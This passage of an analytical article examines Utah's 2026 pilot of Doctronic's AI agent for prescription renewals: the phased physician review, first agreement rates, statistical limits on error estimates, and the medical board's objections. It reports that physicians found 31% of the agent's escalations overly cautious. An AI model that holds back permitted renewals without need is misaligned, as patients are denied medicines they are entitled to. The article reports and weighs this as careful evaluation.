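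The case for the trial is that running out of medicine also harms patients. A state memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. An agent that refused every doubtful request would therefore do some harm too.

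### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the trial on 6 January 2026. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine.
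2. Software reads the label and looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription, for example with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
3. The agent asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician.
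5. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

The agreement lists 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agent may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and the list leaves out injections and short courses of antibiotics. The list did include some drugs that can be dangerous, such as the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the irregular heartbeat drug flecainide.

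The photograph, the Surescripts record and the patient's answers all give the agent outside feedback. But a patient may not know that their kidney function has worsened, and Surescripts mainly shows which medicines a pharmacy has dispensed. Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, but that model can't supply missing test results.

### Three phases of review

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
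|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Press accounts of these phases differ. At the launch, Medical Economics (2026) described a trial in which AI approves some renewals without a physician's signature, but this can't happen before phase two. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase two, while the agreement requires them to check every decision. Some reports also applied the 250 reviews to each of the agreement's nine drug classes, which would have meant 2,250 reviews, but the 250 in the agreement are the first 250 patients across all classes.

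The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the agent, but it doesn't set a minimum rate. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, the Utah Department of Commerce wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase two begins, but it didn't define consistent safety with a number. The agreement also doesn't require the agent to return to phase one when Doctronic changes the underlying model.

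### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second physician reviewed that 9%. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

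The reported results don't include the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. As few as 46 cases could have produced all of these percentages. In that case, the agent would have recommended 33 renewals and escalated the other 13 cases, four of them unnecessarily. The first physician would have approved 30 of the renewals, and the second another two. At the upper end, phase one should cover 250 patients. The table shows the 95% uncertainty ranges for 46 and for 250 cases.

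| Result | Reported | Range with 46 cases | Range with 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% | 57–83% | 66–77% |
| First physician agreed | 91% | 76–97% | 86–94% |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% | 85–99% | 94–99% |
| Escalation was overly cautious | 31% | 13–58% | 22–43% |

There could be more than 250 cases, because some patients renew several medicines. Pavelle says many come back for a second or third. But ten renewals for one patient provide less evidence than ten renewals for ten patients, since the agent may make the same mistake about that patient each time.

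The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, which could only raise the approval rate. If two physicians each approved 91% of renewals at random, 99.2% would have approval from at least one of them. A fairer test would also have sent some of the approved renewals to a second physician, who might have objected to a few.

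Utah has set a stricter standard for another company, Legion Health. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's agent on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short of both thresholds, and 97% would also miss them. The comparison is rough, because a request for more information may not count as a disagreement in Legion's trial.

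### Agreement and correctness

A physician can agree with the agent and still be wrong. In Doctronic's trial, the reviewers judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. If the agent didn't ask about a recent fall, the physician might not think of it either, and the two would agree on a renewal that could be dangerous for somebody taking a blood thinner. Agreement rates are poor at revealing omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the treatment plans that Wu and colleagues studied.

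The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and the company benefits if the agent reaches the next phase. The reviewers still questioned 9% of the renewals. Independent physicians might have questioned more, though even they may trust a recommendation too readily, as the experiments on automation bias found.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that physician reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging if the physicians are careful, but two physicians who both renew a medicine without checking the patient's blood tests will also agree.

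Little is known about how many errors physicians make when they renew prescriptions themselves. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) writes in a memorandum of 6 May that clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with limited review of recent tests. The office concedes that precise national data are limited. Pharmacists in Utah can also give emergency refills of many medicines without the prescriber's approval. The agent may well be more thorough than either process, since it asks every patient the same questions. But the results have no comparison group, so they can't show whether the agent makes fewer errors than ordinary care.

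In a better test, independent physicians would see each patient's full medical record and judge renewals by the agent and by other physicians, without knowing which was which. The state could also follow patients for several months to see who had side effects or went to hospital. The agreement requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but the company may not hear about a patient who goes to another provider.

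About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic itself rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thinks the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that the agent would be safe without a physician's review, because a physician had to authorise every renewal.

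The evidence from before the trial was also about agreement between the AI and clinicians. Doctronic's proposal cites its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a medicine. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), which summarises a commentary in a medical journal, calls the pre-deployment evidence limited.

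### What the phases can prove

Suppose physicians check n cases, would notice any error, and find none. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is usually taken to be the one that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this is close to

p = 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases without an error. Phases one and two would total 1,250 cases if each patient renews one medicine, and if none of those had an error, the rate could still be as high as 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,740 if the physicians find one error.

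These limits hold only if reviewers catch every error. If physicians notice only 60% of errors, the limit after 250 cases with no errors found rises from 1.2% to about 2%.

A good agent can also fail such a test by bad luck. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. To have a fair chance of approving such an agent, a regulator would have to review many more cases and allow a few errors.

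Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on the cost of a wrong renewal. In the earlier example with a $20 review and a $50,000 error, the agent could act alone under the cost rule at an error rate of up to 0.34%. A clean record across the first two phases would be enough to meet that limit, but a clean record in phase one alone would not. Yet from phase two onwards, patients could take a medicine before any physician had reviewed the decision.

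The average also hides differences between drugs. With 192 drugs and 250 patients, physicians would see most drugs only once or twice, and some not at all. If 2% of the patients took apixaban, phase one would include five apixaban patients. Making no errors in those five decisions would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 45% for that drug.

Random checks in phase three would find few of the remaining errors. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 renewals with an error rate of 0.1%, so ten are wrong. A 10% sample would contain one of the ten on average and would have a 35% chance of containing none. With a 5% sample, the chance of finding none is 60%. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 reviews with no errors, which would take 30,000 renewals with 10% sampling or 60,000 with 5%. Random checks are better at detecting a large change in the error rate. If an update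 raised it to 2%, a 10% sample of the next 1,000 renewals would have about an 88% chance of including at least one error.

Doctronic may also change the agent during the trial. Adam Oskowitz, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians found many escalations overly cautious. Of every 100 requests, the agent escalated about 28, of which 19 were justified and 9 weren't. If tuning let through all 9 unnecessary escalations and 1 justified one, the agent would approve 82 requests, including 1 (1.2%) that a physician thought needed review. The state seems to understand the risk. It called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it.

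### The medical board's call for suspension

The physicians and physician assistants on Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the trial immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another medicine, or may need a different dose. It warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

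The state refused the next day. It pointed out that a licensed physician still approved every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. It invited the board, which is only advisory, to examine the results and comment on future proposals. In a footnote, it also criticised the board's members for acting outside a public meeting.

The state's main argument is convincing for phase one, because physician approval protects the first 250 patients, but it doesn't resolve the board's objection to renewals without a physician. Later patients' safety without that approval depends on the agent's error rate, and the state had not yet published any results when it replied.

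Perrone reports that the five-member board overseeing the trial consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, shared the medical board's concern and in June urged it to press for strong safeguards. The state has since formed a working group with the medical board. The state's slides also list a health advisory group that includes physicians and Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor who had criticised the trial.

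### Medical records and risky drugs

The May memorandum discussed whether the agent should have to see a patient's medical record. A full record may contain kidney and liver tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes. It could also show that a doctor stopped a medicine last week, even if the old prescription is still active in Surescripts.

The office compared three options:

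- The agent may renew only if it can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free video appointment.
- Doctronic must recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit, but the patient may decline and give a reason.
- Nothing changes.

The office recommended letting patients decline. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also argued that a full record would add only a little safety, because the drug list already omits medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring.

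That argument is weak, because in the same memorandum the office calls for laboratory tests for several drugs on the list. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a physician after about 90 days, and have current test results on file. Patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. The office also wanted to remove flecainide from the list and limit renewals of steroids such as prednisone. It acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers.

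These changes would still make the agent considerably safer, especially if a program blocks the renewal whenever a required test result is missing. According to the state's slides, one drug has been removed from the list, the rules for certain others are clearer, and the requirements on records are better.

In the memorandum, the office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which excluded liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Doctronic's liability for errors affects how many it will tolerate. The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but courts have not yet had to decide whether it has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, and Mello thinks the answer is unclear, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting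 with a new role for AI* (2026).

### The FDA's position

Utah's agreement waives only state rules, so Doctronic remains subject to federal law. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots but was committed to encouraging medical innovation while keeping safety central.

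The FDA has therefore neither approved the agent nor tried to stop it. Its inaction isn't evidence that the agent is safe, since the FDA normally judges safety when it authorises a product. It also leaves each state to decide how much evidence to require, so a state with lower standards than Utah's could let the agent act alone sooner. Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. Utah's slides include a possible long-term alternative, in which the FDA would evaluate an AI system's training and the state would supervise the system through a "digital residency", as hospitals do with new doctors.

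### Where the trial stands in late 2026

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Around August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the trial was still in phase one and that the state had started an independent review of the results. There were no plans for such a review in March, when the commentary summarised by Stanford Law School appeared.

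In October Utah approved three more trials, which cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). A first prescription is harder than a renewal, because no doctor has yet decided that the medicine suits the patient. All three trials could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They will have outside evaluators from the start, which is an improvement on Doctronic's trial (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the state's programme (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

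Bruce still listed Doctronic among the trials on 9 October. The original 12 months of its trial ended on 24 October, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. It is unclear whether the state has granted one. Without an extension, Doctronic would have had to submit a final report by late November.

Even with a full extension, the agreement may run out before the agent reaches phase three. If phase one had not yet reached 250 patients after seven months, fewer than 36 joined each month on average. At that rate, enrolling the 1,000 patients of phase two would take more than two years, and enrolling 3,000 would take about seven. However, enrolment could easily grow, and the state may have kept phase one open after the 250th patient.
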